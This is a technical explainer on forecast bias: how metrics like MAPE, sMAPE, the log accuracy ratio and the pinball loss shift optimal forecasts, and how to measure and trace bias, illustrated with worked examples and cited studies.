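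The relevant $\sigma$ is the uncertainty left after the model has used all its inputs, so a series can vary widely over the year and still have a small $\sigma$. An electricity load forecast with a $\sigma$ of 0.03 would be only 0.13% too low. But uncertainty usually increases with the forecast horizon. If a model trained on MAPE has a $\sigma$ of 0.1 for next month and 0.3 for next year, its forecasts will go from 1.5% below the mean to 13% below it, and a planner could easily mistake this for a forecast of falling demand.

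The size of the MAPE gives a rough idea of how far it pulls forecasts down. For a lognormal outcome, the lowest possible MAPE is the probability that a standard normal variable falls between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.

| σ | Lowest possible MAPE | MAPE when forecasting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| 0.3 | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 197.2% |

A team that trains on MAPE and reaches about 8% probably has little to worry about, but one that reaches 38% may be forecasting almost a third too low. These figures are only a guide, because an average over many products mixes steady series with volatile ones. At a $\sigma$ of 1, forecasting the mean gives a MAPE of 197%, so a forecaster who knew the true mean and reported it would score worse than one who always forecast zero, which gives a MAPE of 100%.

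Rostami-Tabar says the MAPE optimum for skewed distributions is close to the mode, the most likely value. The two are equal for the lognormal distribution, but Kolassa notes that this is a coincidence. A gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a mode of 1 has a MAPE optimum of 0.693, 65% below the mean.

Adding up MAPE-optimal forecasts understates the total by more than adding up medians does. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* calculates that the MAPE-optimal forecasts for two independent series of this kind sum to 1.386, while the MAPE-optimal forecast for their total is 2.674 and the mean is 4. With 100 such products, the separate forecasts would sum to 69 units, while the MAPE-optimal forecast for the total would be about 199 and the mean 200. A retailer that measures MAPE product by product could therefore order only about a third of what it sells,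 even though measuring MAPE for the whole warehouse would cause almost no bias.

### Changing the divisor

Forecasters have long disagreed about what to divide by. SAS's *The Argument for Max(Forecast,Actual)* (2010) reports an informal survey of forecasters by Green and Tashman in which 56% preferred the actual value, 15% preferred the forecast and 29% wanted something else, such as the average of the two. Kolassa and Martin tested four alternatives to the standard formula on their die and, according to an account on the forecasting blog of the software company SAS, found that each of them can encourage a biased forecast. These are the best forecasts under each formula, with 3.5 as the unbiased answer:

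| Absolute error divided by | Best forecast | Average error at that forecast | Average error at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value (MAPE) | 2 | 51.7% | 71.0% |
| Actual value, capped at 100% | 3 | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Larger of actual and forecast | 4 | 33.9% | 35.5% |
| Average of actual and forecast (sMAPE) | 4 | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| Forecast | 5 | 36.7% | 42.9% |

The capped version is a fair test of the popular explanation because it applies the same limit to errors in both directions. It moves the best forecast from 2 to 3, so very large errors account for much, but not all, of the downward pull on data as volatile as die rolls.

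Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome reverses the bias. The best forecast is then a median that weights each outcome $y$ by $y$ instead of $1/y$. Jose (2017), in *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*, found both effects in real stock price forecasts when comparing ways of combining several forecasts into one. Methods that always gave a lower figure than the mean or median of the forecasts generally scored better on percentage errors, while methods that gave a higher figure ranked better when errors were divided by the forecast.

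Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) gives the same error, 66.7%, for forecasts of half and double the actual value, such as 5 and 20 when the actual value is 10. MAPE gives 50% and 100%. But sMAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. *Error measures* calculates that, when the actual value is 10, a forecast of 9 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 11 has an error of 9.5%. Dividing by the actual value pulls the best forecast down, but sMAPE also includes the forecast in the divisor, which pushes it up.

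The balance between these two effects depends on the distribution. For the die, trying each value shows that a forecast of 4 gives the lowest sMAPE, 14% above the mean. For the shop's ten weeks, the best forecast is 6, as it was under MAPE, with an sMAPE of 44.9% against 50.8% for the mean. For a lognormal outcome, the two effects cancel at the median, because sMAPE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value and is the same for a ratio and its inverse. The two measures used in the M4 competition, sMAPE and MASE, would then have the same best forecast, which may be one reason they ranked the leading entries almost identically.

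MAPE is undefined when the actual value is zero, and Kolassa warns that some software drops those periods. For the product that sells nothing on 60% of days and 5 units on the others, a forecast of 5 then has a MAPE of 0%, although it is two and a half times average sales. Changing the divisor, as sMAPE does, can create new problems. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, points out that when the actual value is zero, sMAPE is 200% for any positive forecast. The zero days again have no influence on the choice between positive forecasts, and 5 is the best of them, with an sMAPE of 120%. A forecast of zero produces 0/0 on those days. If the software counts this as no error, the zero forecast has an sMAPE of only 80%. The best forecast can therefore be 5 or 0, depending on how the software handles 0/0.

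Published sMAPE figures are also hard to compare because definitions of the metric vary. Hyndsight describes several that differ when data or forecasts are negative, and Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 competition results with any of them. He prefers the original MAPE where it makes sense, or MASE, and sees little point in using sMAPE except for comparison with M3.

### The log accuracy ratio

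Tofallis proposes measuring relative error differently, by taking the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value, squaring it and averaging the results.

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right)^2$$

Like sMAPE, this measure gives the same error to a forecast of half the actual value as to a forecast of double. It is a squared error on logarithms, so the best forecast is always the geometric mean, whereas the best forecast under sMAPE is not always a familiar statistic.

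Minimising MAPE and minimising the squared log ratio can also produce very different regression lines. If the scatter around a line is lognormal and grows in proportion to the line's height, the MAPE line has $e^{-\sigma^2}$ times the slope of the log-ratio line. At a $\sigma$ of about 0.83, the MAPE line is half as steep. About 80% of outcomes would then lie above it, compared with half above the log-ratio line. The log-ratio line would be 29% below the mean and the MAPE line 65% below it.

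Tofallis ran simulations in which the log ratio was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model. The simulated errors multiplied the outcome by a random factor, the setting that best suits a measure based on ratios. Many sales and cost series look roughly like this, with more scatter at higher levels, so the result is useful. It is weaker evidence for series with the same scatter at every level.

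The log accuracy ratio reduces the bias of MAPE without removing it, because the forecast that minimizes it is the geometric mean, which is still below the ordinary mean. For the shop, the geometric mean is 8.4, while the MAPE forecast is 6 and the mean is 10. For the die, it is 2.99, which is 14% too low. For lognormal outcomes, it equals the median, so choosing the log ratio over MAPE at a $\sigma$ of 0.5 reduces the under-forecast from 31% to 12%. Amazon's teams found the same bias in models fitted to the logarithm of sales. A company that wants a relative measure and an unbiased forecast would do better with the Bregman loss based on $y/\hat{y}$, because forecasting the mean minimizes its expected value.

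### When MAPE is a reasonable choice

MAPE is a reasonable choice when people experience errors as percentages. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* gives two examples: in finance, investors often measure gains and losses in relative terms, and customers are sometimes more sensitive to relative than to absolute changes in product prices. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, a post from the supply-chain software company Blue Yonder, accepts percentage errors when the user deliberately ignores scale. Someone forecasting GDP for both Germany and Malta may want a 2% miss to count the same for each. The post rejects MAPE for daily sales of single products in single shops, where a 90% error may amount to one item and be due only to bad luck.

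MAPE, the log accuracy ratio and the Bregman loss all measure relative error, but the forecasts that minimise them for the same shop are 6, 8.4 and 10 respectively, so deciding to measure relative error isn't enough to choose a forecast. MAPE is exactly right only if the cost of an error is proportional to its size as a share of the actual value. For example, an energy supplier's contract might impose a fixed fine for each percentage point of error in its consumption forecast. The (−1)-median would then minimise the expected fine, so it would make sense for the supplier to forecast below the mean. If the supplier also uses a consumption forecast to decide how much electricity to buy, it needs a separate one for that.

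For steady series, the choice makes little practical difference, and MAPE is easy to explain to managers. When $\sigma$ is 0.1, switching from the mean to the MAPE optimum improves MAPE by only a tenth of a percentage point. That is usually too small to change which model a team selects, so much of the criticism of MAPE doesn't apply to forecasts this precise.

*Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* shows that fitting a model by MAPE is the same as fitting it by absolute error with a weight of $1/y$ on each observation. A team that wants the MAPE optimum can therefore use any program that minimises absolute error and accepts weights. A team that prefers percentage errors but needs to avoid low forecasts can keep the weights and penalise under-forecasts more heavily, as the pinball-MAPE does.

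## Measuring bias in a fitted model and tracing its cause

A team should measure a model's bias on held-out data, because some models have a mean error of zero on their training data by construction. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* includes one such model, a Poisson regression that predicts the cost of injury claims, which average about 13,000. Its mean error is zero on the training claims and −125 on the test claims.

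For time series, the test forecasts should start from many dates. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes the rolling-origin method, in which the forecaster moves the starting date forward step by step and forecasts the same number of periods each time. This produces many errors at every horizon, whereas a single starting date produces only one per series.

### Four measures with different zeros

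Four simple measures cover most needs: the mean error, the ratio of total forecast to total actual, the MPE and the share of periods in which the forecast was too high. For the shop's ten weeks of sales, with an exact hit counted as half an over-forecast, they are:

| Measure | Forecast of 6 | Forecast of 10 | Value that indicates no bias | Constant forecast with that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
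| Mean error | +4 | 0 | 0 | 10 (the mean) |
| Total forecast ÷ total actual | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 | 10 (the mean) |
| MPE | +17.0% | −38.3% | 0 | 7.2 (the harmonic mean) |
| Share of over-forecasts | 40% | 65% | 50% | Between 6 and 8 (the median) |

The harmonic mean comes from the formula for MPE. For a constant forecast $\hat{y}$,

$$\text{MPE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{y_t-\hat{y}}{y_t}=1-\hat{y}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{y_t}$$

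which is zero when $\hat{y}$ equals $n$ divided by the sum of $1/y_t$. This number is below the ordinary mean whenever outcomes vary, so a forecast of the true mean always has a negative expected MPE.

For a lognormal outcome, the harmonic mean is $e^{\mu-\sigma^2/2}$, as far below the median on a logarithmic scale as the mean is above it. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, the measures disagree like this:

| Forecast | Total forecast ÷ total actual | MPE | Share of over-forecasts |
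|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −28.4% | 60% |
| Median | 0.88 | −13.3% | 50% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.78 | 0% | 40% |
| MAPE optimum | 0.69 | +11.8% | 31% |

The median forecast is 12% too low in total, but it looks unbiased by its share of over-forecasts and too high by its MPE. A planner who cut the forecast until MPE reached zero would increase the shortfall from 12% to 22%.

Kourentzes, Trapero and Svetunkov (2016), in *Measuring forecasting performance*, advise against MPE because it is asymmetric. They also describe mean directional bias, which runs from −1 to 1 and uses only the direction of each error. Like the share of over-forecasts, it can be compared between products of any size, but it gives an error of one unit the same weight as an error of a thousand. The mean error and the ratio of totals are the right measures for decisions about stock or capacity, and the ratio is easier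 to compare between products. Mean directional bias and the share of over-forecasts are more useful for finding the cause of a bias.

### Allowing for correlated errors

No real forecast has a mean error of exactly zero, so the next step is to rule out chance. *Error measures* describes a common rule of thumb based on the tracking signal, which is the running sum of the errors divided by the MAE. A signal consistently beyond ±4 counts as evidence of bias. The forecast of 6 ends the ten weeks with a signal of 40/4.8 = 8.3. But the running sum of an unbiased forecast's errors also tends to move further from zero over time. With independent, normally distributed errors, the signal has a standard deviation of about 4 after ten periods and 8 after forty, so a fixed limit of ±4 produces many false alarms in a long series.

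A confidence interval for the mean error avoids this problem. The usual standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of their number. For the forecast of 6, this is 2.2 units, so the mean error of 4 is 1.8 standard errors from zero. Ten weeks of data are not quite enough to rule out chance, even though the forecast was 40% below sales on average.

This formula assumes independent errors, but the errors in business forecasts often aren't independent. In *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026) examined four years of weekly forecasts for 153 products of a consumer goods company. Successive errors had a strong positive correlation for 50.3% of the products. In that group, the correlation averaged 0.35 and reached 0.69.

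If each error depends on the previous one with correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the mean grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$. This factor is 1.4 for a correlation of 0.35 and 2.3 for 0.69. A mean error that appears to be 2.5 standard errors from zero would be 1.7 away in the first case and 1.1 in the second. The analyst should subtract the mean error before estimating $\rho$, because a constant bias also makes successive errors look correlated.

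The block bootstrap doesn't need a formula for the correlation. The analyst cuts the errors into blocks of consecutive periods, draws blocks at random with replacement until they fill a series of the original length, and calculates the mean error. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the mean errors form the interval. Blocks need to be longer than the span over which errors are correlated. If a company forecasts the next four weeks of demand every week, for example, consecutive forecasts share three weeks of demand. When one holiday or heatwave affects many products, the analyst should also draw the same weeks for all of them.

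### Testing whether the metric explains the bias

A metric rewards a bias of a particular size, which the analyst can compare with the observed one. For positive outcomes that are roughly lognormal, the steps are:

1. Calculate $\log(y_t/\hat{y}_t)$ for each held-out forecast and take the standard deviation as $\sigma$. Multiplying every forecast by the same number does not change this figure, so a constant percentage bias does not distort it.
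2. Work out the ratio of total forecast to total actual that the training loss rewards. It is 1 for squared error, $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$ for absolute error and $e^{-1.5\sigma^2}$ for MAPE.
3. Compare this with the observed ratio and its confidence interval.

Suppose a model trained on MAPE has a $\sigma$ of 0.3. The predicted ratio is 0.87, so an observed ratio of 0.88 needs no further explanation. If the observed ratio were 0.75, dividing it by 0.87 would give 0.86, so some other cause would account for the remaining shortfall of about 14%.

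The direction of the bias alone can show whether the metric caused it. In right-skewed data, the forecast that minimizes MAE or MAPE does not exceed the mean, except in special cases such as the low counts described earlier. When a model trained on MAPE over-forecasts, as researchers have found in electricity load forecasting, the bias therefore usually points to another cause.

The predicted bias is approximate. The measured $\sigma$ includes the model's own mistakes as well as the unpredictability of the outcome, so the prediction tends to overstate the bias that the metric explains. Bias also grows faster than $\sigma$, so it is better to predict it separately for each series and horizon than from one pooled $\sigma$. If a team trained on squared error but chose between models by MAPE, the bias from the metric could be anywhere from zero to the full MAPE effect.

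A second test works for any distribution. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* lists, for each feature of a distribution, a quantity that averages zero when the forecast is right. For the mean, this quantity is the error. For a median forecast, half the forecasts should be too high. For a τ-quantile forecast, that share should be τ. For a forecast that minimizes MAPE, over-forecasts should carry half the total weight when each period is weighted by one divided by its actual value.

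A model trained on MAE might produce forecasts that add up to 12% less than sales. If half of its forecasts are too high, the loss explains the shortfall. If only 35% are too high, the forecasts are below the median as well, and something else is wrong. Checking the share of forecasts that are too high is the better test when the data are far from lognormal, though it can still miss errors that cancel between products.

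One model of the claims data, a set of boosted decision trees, was trained with the gamma deviance. This is twice the Bregman loss based on $y/\hat{y}$, so its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the mean. Minimizing it should therefore leave no bias, but the model's test predictions were too low by 2,044 on average, or 16% of the mean claim. A t-test that treats the claims as independent practically rules out chance, so the bias must come from how the model was built or fitted. Stopping the training early can produce this kind of error.

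### Other causes and their direction

**Converting back from logarithms** makes forecasts too low, as Amazon's teams found. Titova (2019), in *Using Asymmetric Loss Functions in Time Series Econometrics*, gives the size of the bias. If a model forecasts the logarithm as $\hat{x}$ and its error is $\varepsilon$, the expected outcome is

$$e^{\hat{x}}\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\varepsilon}\right]$$

The second factor is greater than 1 whenever the error varies, and simply converting $\hat{x}$ back leaves it out. For normally distributed errors, the factor is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The converted forecast is then the median, so the analyst cannot tell from the size of the bias whether the model was fitted by squared error on logarithms or trained on MAE, and has to look at how the team built the model.

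Predictions from a regression on the logarithm of the injury claims were too low by 11,049 on average, while the mean claim in the test set was 13,025. Multiplying them by 6.64, a factor calculated from the training claims, reduced the mean error to −109.

Titova compares several corrections in simulations. One multiplies the forecast by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, using the estimated variance, and another multiplies it by the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ over past errors. The first was generally preferable in smaller samples, even when the errors were not normal. But when each value in a series depended very strongly on the one before, correcting the bias sometimes increased the MSE, because the correction factor was hard to estimate.

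**A changed trend** causes under-forecasting when growth speeds up and over-forecasting when it slows. The errors typically start at a recognisable date and grow with the horizon. Metric-driven bias can also grow with the horizon, so the analyst should compare the observed and predicted ratios separately for short and long horizons.

**Stock-outs** hide demand, because a shop cannot record sales of goods it does not have. Suppose the ten weekly sales figures were actually demand, and the shop stocked only 12 units each week. Recorded sales in the two best weeks would be 12 each instead of 20 and 24, and the average would fall from 10 to 8. A model that forecast 8 would have a mean error of zero on recorded sales but would be 20% below average demand. If the shop then ordered less because of the forecast, it would sell out even more often.

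Leaving out the sold-out weeks makes the problem worse, because demand was highest in those weeks. Demand in the other seven weeks averages 6.3, so a correct forecast of 10 would look far too high. A company needs to estimate its lost sales before it can measure this bias.

**Human adjustment** can bias forecasts upward or downward, depending on what the people making the changes want or fear. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues cite a 1994 survey in which about 45% of planners reported changing statistical forecasts by hand, and note that this sometimes improves accuracy. In their own data, forecasts were systematically too high. For 23 of the company's 218 products, mostly new ones with low sales, they were so high that the formula for safety stock could produce a negative number.

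Government forecasts can also be biased. Titova re-examined European Commission forecasts for 12 member states and largely confirmed an earlier finding that they were somewhat optimistic, though less one-sided over time. Saving the model's original forecast lets an analyst compare its mean error with that of the adjusted version. The difference is the bias that people added or removed.

**Pooled training**, in which one model learns from many series at once, can bias small and large series in opposite directions. *SPADE-S* (Wolff, Zhu et al., 2025), a paper on demand forecasting at Amazon, shows how the loss function contributes to this. If every series has the same percentage error, a series' share of the total pinball loss or MAE is proportional to its size, and its share of the MSE is proportional to its size squared. A product that sells 1,000 units a week therefore adds 100 times as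 much to the MAE as one that sells 10, and 10,000 times as much to the MSE.

These weights do harm when series have to share parameters, because the model then can't fit each one separately. Suppose a model must use one growth rate for both products, and sales of the large one rise from 1,000 to 1,100 while sales of the small one fall from 10 to 9. Under MSE the best common rate is almost exactly 10%. The small product's forecast is then 11, which is 22% too high, but the combined forecast is only 0.2% too high.

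The mix of products in the training sample also affects the direction of the bias. In one Amazon dataset of about 700 million series, 64% had no sales in the previous year. Wolff and colleagues found that sampling series at random made forecasts too low for the big sellers. Sampling every series in proportion to its sales made the 0.9-quantile forecasts far too high for products with no recent sales, and there were so many of these products that the forecasts were too high overall.

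In another dataset, about 90% of the series had no recent sales, and training on them pulled down the forecasts for products that did sell. SPADE-S sends the inactive series to a separate small network, which reduced the measured under-forecasting of the 0.9-quantile by 22% for fast-selling products. This is good evidence that the inactive series contributed to the bias, although the researchers changed other parts of the model at the same time.

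### Finding bias that cancels out

An overall mean error near zero can hide large errors of opposite sign. After the correction by 6.64, the regression on logarithms had a mean error of zero on the training claims, but its predictions were too low for women and too high for men by amounts that cancelled exactly. Analysts should therefore calculate the mean error by series, horizon, forecast level and any other grouping that affects decisions.

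The groups must depend only on information available when the forecast was made. If the shop grouped its weeks by actual sales, any sensible forecast, including the unbiased forecast of 10, would look too low in the busy weeks and too high in the slow ones. Grouping by the level of the forecast avoids this.

The standard check on forecast level is the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, named after the economists who proposed it in 1969. It fits a straight line to the outcomes:

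$$y_t=a+b\,\hat{y}_t+e_t$$

A forecast that is unbiased at every level has $a=0$ and $b=1$. If the relative spread of outcomes is the same at every level, metric-driven bias leaves the intercept at zero and changes the slope. For a lognormal outcome with $\sigma$ = 0.5, a perfect model trained on MAPE would have a slope of 1.45. A slope below 1 often means that the model reacts to noise, so its highest forecasts are too high and its lowest are too low.

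Failing this test does not make a forecast worse than one that passes. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, split the average loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is the loss that correcting the forecasts with the regression line would remove. Discrimination is the benefit of telling high outcomes from low ones, and uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast. One study compared two models' forecasts of the daily variance of returns on US stock index futures from 2008 to 2022.

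| Model | Average loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value of the regression test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, which uses prices within the day | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 0.001 |
| GARCH, which uses daily returns | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 0.991 |

The HAR model clearly fails the regression test for bias but still has a much lower loss. Miscalibration accounts for only about 2% of that loss, so a team that rejected the model for bias would lose far more accuracy than it would gain by removing the bias. The regression test detects bias but doesn't measure how much it adds to the loss, which is why the decomposition is also useful.

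It is also useful to group forecasts by market condition. Chagas, Bento and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting*, tested forecasts of volatility over the next five days for two cryptocurrencies and five exchange-traded funds. They used a neural network to summarise each 64-day window of market data, then sorted each asset's windows into calm, intermediate and stressed regimes. They learned the regimes from training data only and assigned them without knowing the outcome.

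PatchTST, a transformer model, had an overall mean error of zero to three decimal places, but its forecasts in calm regimes were too high by an average of 0.014 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.024). Volatility in those regimes averaged only about 0.026. Since calm periods made up about a fifth of the test data, its forecasts must have been too low by roughly 0.003 on average the rest of the time. An LSTM, another type of neural network, had the lowest squared error, but its forecasts were too low by an average of 0.003 overall and 0.006 in the intermediate regime.

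Chagas and colleagues report intervals for 15 models, six of which had a statistically significant bias in their worst regime. Some of these biases may be due to luck, because picking the worst of three regimes gives each model three chances to show one. If the regimes were independent, about two of 15 unbiased models would show a significant bias in at least one regime. Luck is unlikely to explain PatchTST's result, because its interval is far from zero, but the intervals for two of the six models, both based on decision trees, only just exclude zero.

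The study also measures how often forecasts were too low in the top tenth of actual outcomes. This is weaker evidence of bias, because even a perfect forecast of the mean would usually be too low in periods chosen for their high volatility.

### Why bias differs between parts and totals

The sum of the product forecasts and a direct forecast of the total can be biased in opposite directions. This happens because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians, and the same is true of MAPE-optimal forecasts. Suppose two products each have a 60% chance of selling 10 units and a 40% chance of selling 20, independently of each other. Mean sales are 14 units for each product and 28 for both. The forecast that minimises either MAE or MAPE is 10 for each product, so the two forecasts sum to 20, which is 8 below the mean. The direct forecast of the total that minimises either metric is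 30, which is 2 above the mean.

Total sales are 20 with a probability of 36%, 30 with 48% and 40 with 16%. A forecast of 30 for the total minimises either metric. The product forecasts are 29% too low in total, while this direct forecast is 7% too high, although both come from the same correct probabilities.

Analysts can easily mistake such a gap between product forecasts and a total forecast for a fault in one of the models. The size of the gap depends on how the products move together, even more under MAPE than under MAE. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* gives an example with two gamma-distributed series whose separate MAPE-optimal forecasts add up to 1.386. The MAPE-optimal forecast of their total is 1.667 when the series have a strong positive correlation and 3.556 when they have a strong negative one.

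Forcing the forecasts to add up stops at least some of them from minimising MAPE. The paper compares this to requiring 95% quantiles to add up, which few statisticians would do, since the 95% quantile of total demand is almost always below the sum of the separate quantiles. It recommends forecasting the joint distribution of all the series and deriving each number from that. Whichever forecasts a company uses, it should measure bias at the level where it makes decisions.

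## Using the pinball loss to move a forecast up or down

A team that has measured a model's bias can retrain the model with a loss that weights the two directions of error unequally. The simplest is the pinball loss, which multiplies every under-forecast by τ and every over-forecast by 1 − τ:

$$L_\tau(y,\hat{y})=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y\ge\hat{y}\\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y<\hat{y}\end{cases}$$

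At τ = 0.75, a forecast that is 10 units too low has a loss of 7.5, and one that is 10 units too high has a loss of 2.5. At τ = 0.5 both losses are 5, half the absolute error, so the best forecast is the same as under MAE. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the pinball loss to train neural networks that forecast the unemployment rate, and lists "quantile loss", "check loss", "tick loss" and "lin-lin loss" as other names for it.

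The optimal point forecast follows from the same argument as for absolute error. If the forecast rises by a small step $\delta$, the loss falls by $\tau\delta$ for outcomes above the forecast and rises by $(1-\tau)\delta$ for outcomes at or below it. With $F(\hat{y})$ for the probability that the outcome is at or below the forecast, the expected loss changes by about

$$\delta\,\left[(1-\tau)\,F(\hat{y})-\tau\,\big(1-F(\hat{y})\big)\right]=\delta\,\left[F(\hat{y})-\tau\right]$$

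Raising the forecast lowers the expected loss as long as $F(\hat{y})$ is below τ. The two slopes balance when $F(\hat{y})=\tau$, so the optimal forecast is the τ-quantile. Koenker, in *Quantile Regression*, gives the example of an underestimate that incurs three times the loss of an equal overestimate. The best forecast is the 75th percentile, because the outcome is three times as likely to fall below it as above it.

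According to Koenker, a forecast minimizes the average pinball loss over $n$ past values when $n\tau$ lies between the number of values below the forecast and the number at or below it. For the shop's ten weeks and τ = 0.75, $n\tau$ is 7.5. Seven weeks had sales below 12 and eight had sales of 12 or less, so the best forecast is 12. Its average pinball loss is 2.5, compared with 2.6 for a forecast of 10 and 2.9 for a forecast of 20.

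*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) showed that minimising the pinball loss, which gives a quantile of a single sample, also works for fitting a linear model, in which the forecast depends on inputs such as price or temperature. Koenker traces the single-sample result to a 1964 paper by Fox and Rubin, and Gneiting cites a 1961 work by Raiffa and Schlaifer. Training a neural network on the same loss replaces the linear formula with a more flexible one.

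### Why training settles at a share of τ

A network learns by following the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast rises. For the pinball loss, the gradient takes only two values:

$$\frac{\partial L_\tau}{\partial\hat{y}}=\begin{cases}-\tau & \text{if } y>\hat{y}\\ 1-\tau & \text{if } y<\hat{y}\end{cases}$$

Each training step moves the forecast against the gradient. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the forecast goes up by $\eta\tau$ after an under-forecast and down by $\eta(1-\tau)$ after an over-forecast. At $\tau = 0.9$, the upward steps are nine times as large as the downward ones, so the forecast keeps rising until over-forecasts are nine times as common as under-forecasts, which puts 90% of outcomes below it.

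For a model that updates a single forecast after every outcome, the proof takes one line. After $T$ steps the forecast has moved by the sum of all its steps, which is

$$\hat{y}_{T+1}-\hat{y}_1=\eta\,T\,\left(\tau-\text{share of over-forecasts}\right)$$

If the outcomes always lie between 0 and 100 and $\eta$ is 1, the forecast can't end up more than 101 units from where it started. So after 10,000 steps, the share of over-forecasts is within about one percentage point of τ, regardless of the order of the outcomes. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) prove general results of this kind for constant learning rates in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*. By the same argument, the average forecast equals the average outcome when the loss is squared error. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) points out that quantile tracking, a method that adjusts an existing quantile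 forecast after each outcome, is the same procedure applied to the size of the adjustment.

A network trained repeatedly on a fixed set of data behaves similarly. Its last layer normally adds a constant to every forecast, and the gradient for this constant is the sum of the gradients for all the training examples. That sum is zero only when a share τ of the training outcomes lies below their forecasts.

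A forecast can be too high the right share of the time and still be bad. Predicting a million units on nine days out of ten and zero on the tenth would also be too high 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that forecasts can meet the balance condition without coming close to the lowest possible loss.

The gradient also doesn't depend on the size of an error, so the forecast ignores how extreme outcomes are, just as the median does. With τ = 0.65, the shop's forecast would stay at 10 no matter how high sales in the best week had been, even though higher sales would raise the mean. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) states that the pinball loss targets quantiles, not means. A particular τ can make the forecast equal the mean, but it stops doing so if the shape of the distribution changes.

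On new data, the share below the forecast tends to miss τ. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, study a linear model with $d$ inputs and $n$ training observations. When $d/n$ is small and τ is above one half, they prove that the share of new outcomes below the forecast is roughly

$$\tau-\left(\tau-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{d}{n}$$

With τ = 0.9 and ten observations per input, the formula gives a share of 86% instead of 90%. For τ below one half, the share is too high rather than too low by the same formula, so overfitting pulls it towards one half from either side. The error is small for the moderate values of τ that usually correct a bias. At τ = 0.6, with the same ten observations per input, the share would be 59%.

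The miss can be much larger in flexible models. Bai and colleagues found severe misses in neural networks trained on real data. They also proved that if a linear model has far more inputs than observations and fits its training data exactly, about half of new outcomes fall below its forecast when the noise is symmetric. The value of τ makes no difference, because a model that reproduces every training outcome has a pinball loss of zero for any τ.

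Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) tested whether training at a more extreme τ can make up for this in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*. In simulations with 300 observations, they aimed for 10% of outcomes to fall above the forecast, but with an ordinary model with 90 inputs, more than 20% did. Raising τ brought the share back to 10% when the model had up to about one input for every ten observations. With more inputs, even a τ close to 1 was not enough, and the model also needed a penalty on large coefficients. If a team's forecasts barely respond to τ, the model may therefore be overfitting, which is worth checking before trying more extreme values.

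### Pinball-MAPE and other tilted losses

The pinball loss can also tilt a percentage error. *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* proposes the pinball-MAPE, which divides each error by the actual value:

$$\text{P-MAPE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\begin{cases}200\,\tau\,(y_t-\hat{y}_t)/y_t & \text{if } y_t\ge\hat{y}_t\\ 200\,(1-\tau)\,(\hat{y}_t-y_t)/y_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

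The factor of 200 makes this loss equal to MAPE, in percent, when τ is 0.5. As with the plain pinball loss, a higher τ raises the forecast and a lower τ lowers it.

Its gradient is $-200\,\tau/y$ for an under-forecast and $200\,(1-\tau)/y$ for an over-forecast. Setting the expected gradient to zero gives

$$(1-\tau)\int_0^{\hat{y}}\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy=\tau\int_{\hat{y}}^{\infty}\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

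If each outcome $y$ is weighted by $1/y$, the integral on the left is the total weight below the forecast and the integral on the right is the total weight above it. The two sides are equal when a share τ of the total weight lies below the forecast. The optimal forecast is therefore the τ-quantile of the $1/y$-weighted distribution, whose median minimises MAPE. Gneiting's theorem on weighted losses gives the same result because it applies to quantiles as well as medians.

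For the shop, each forecast below is optimal over a range of τ:

| Forecast | τ with the pinball loss | τ with pinball-MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Below 0.10 | Below 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| 10 (the mean) | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.80 to 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
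| 24 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.97 |

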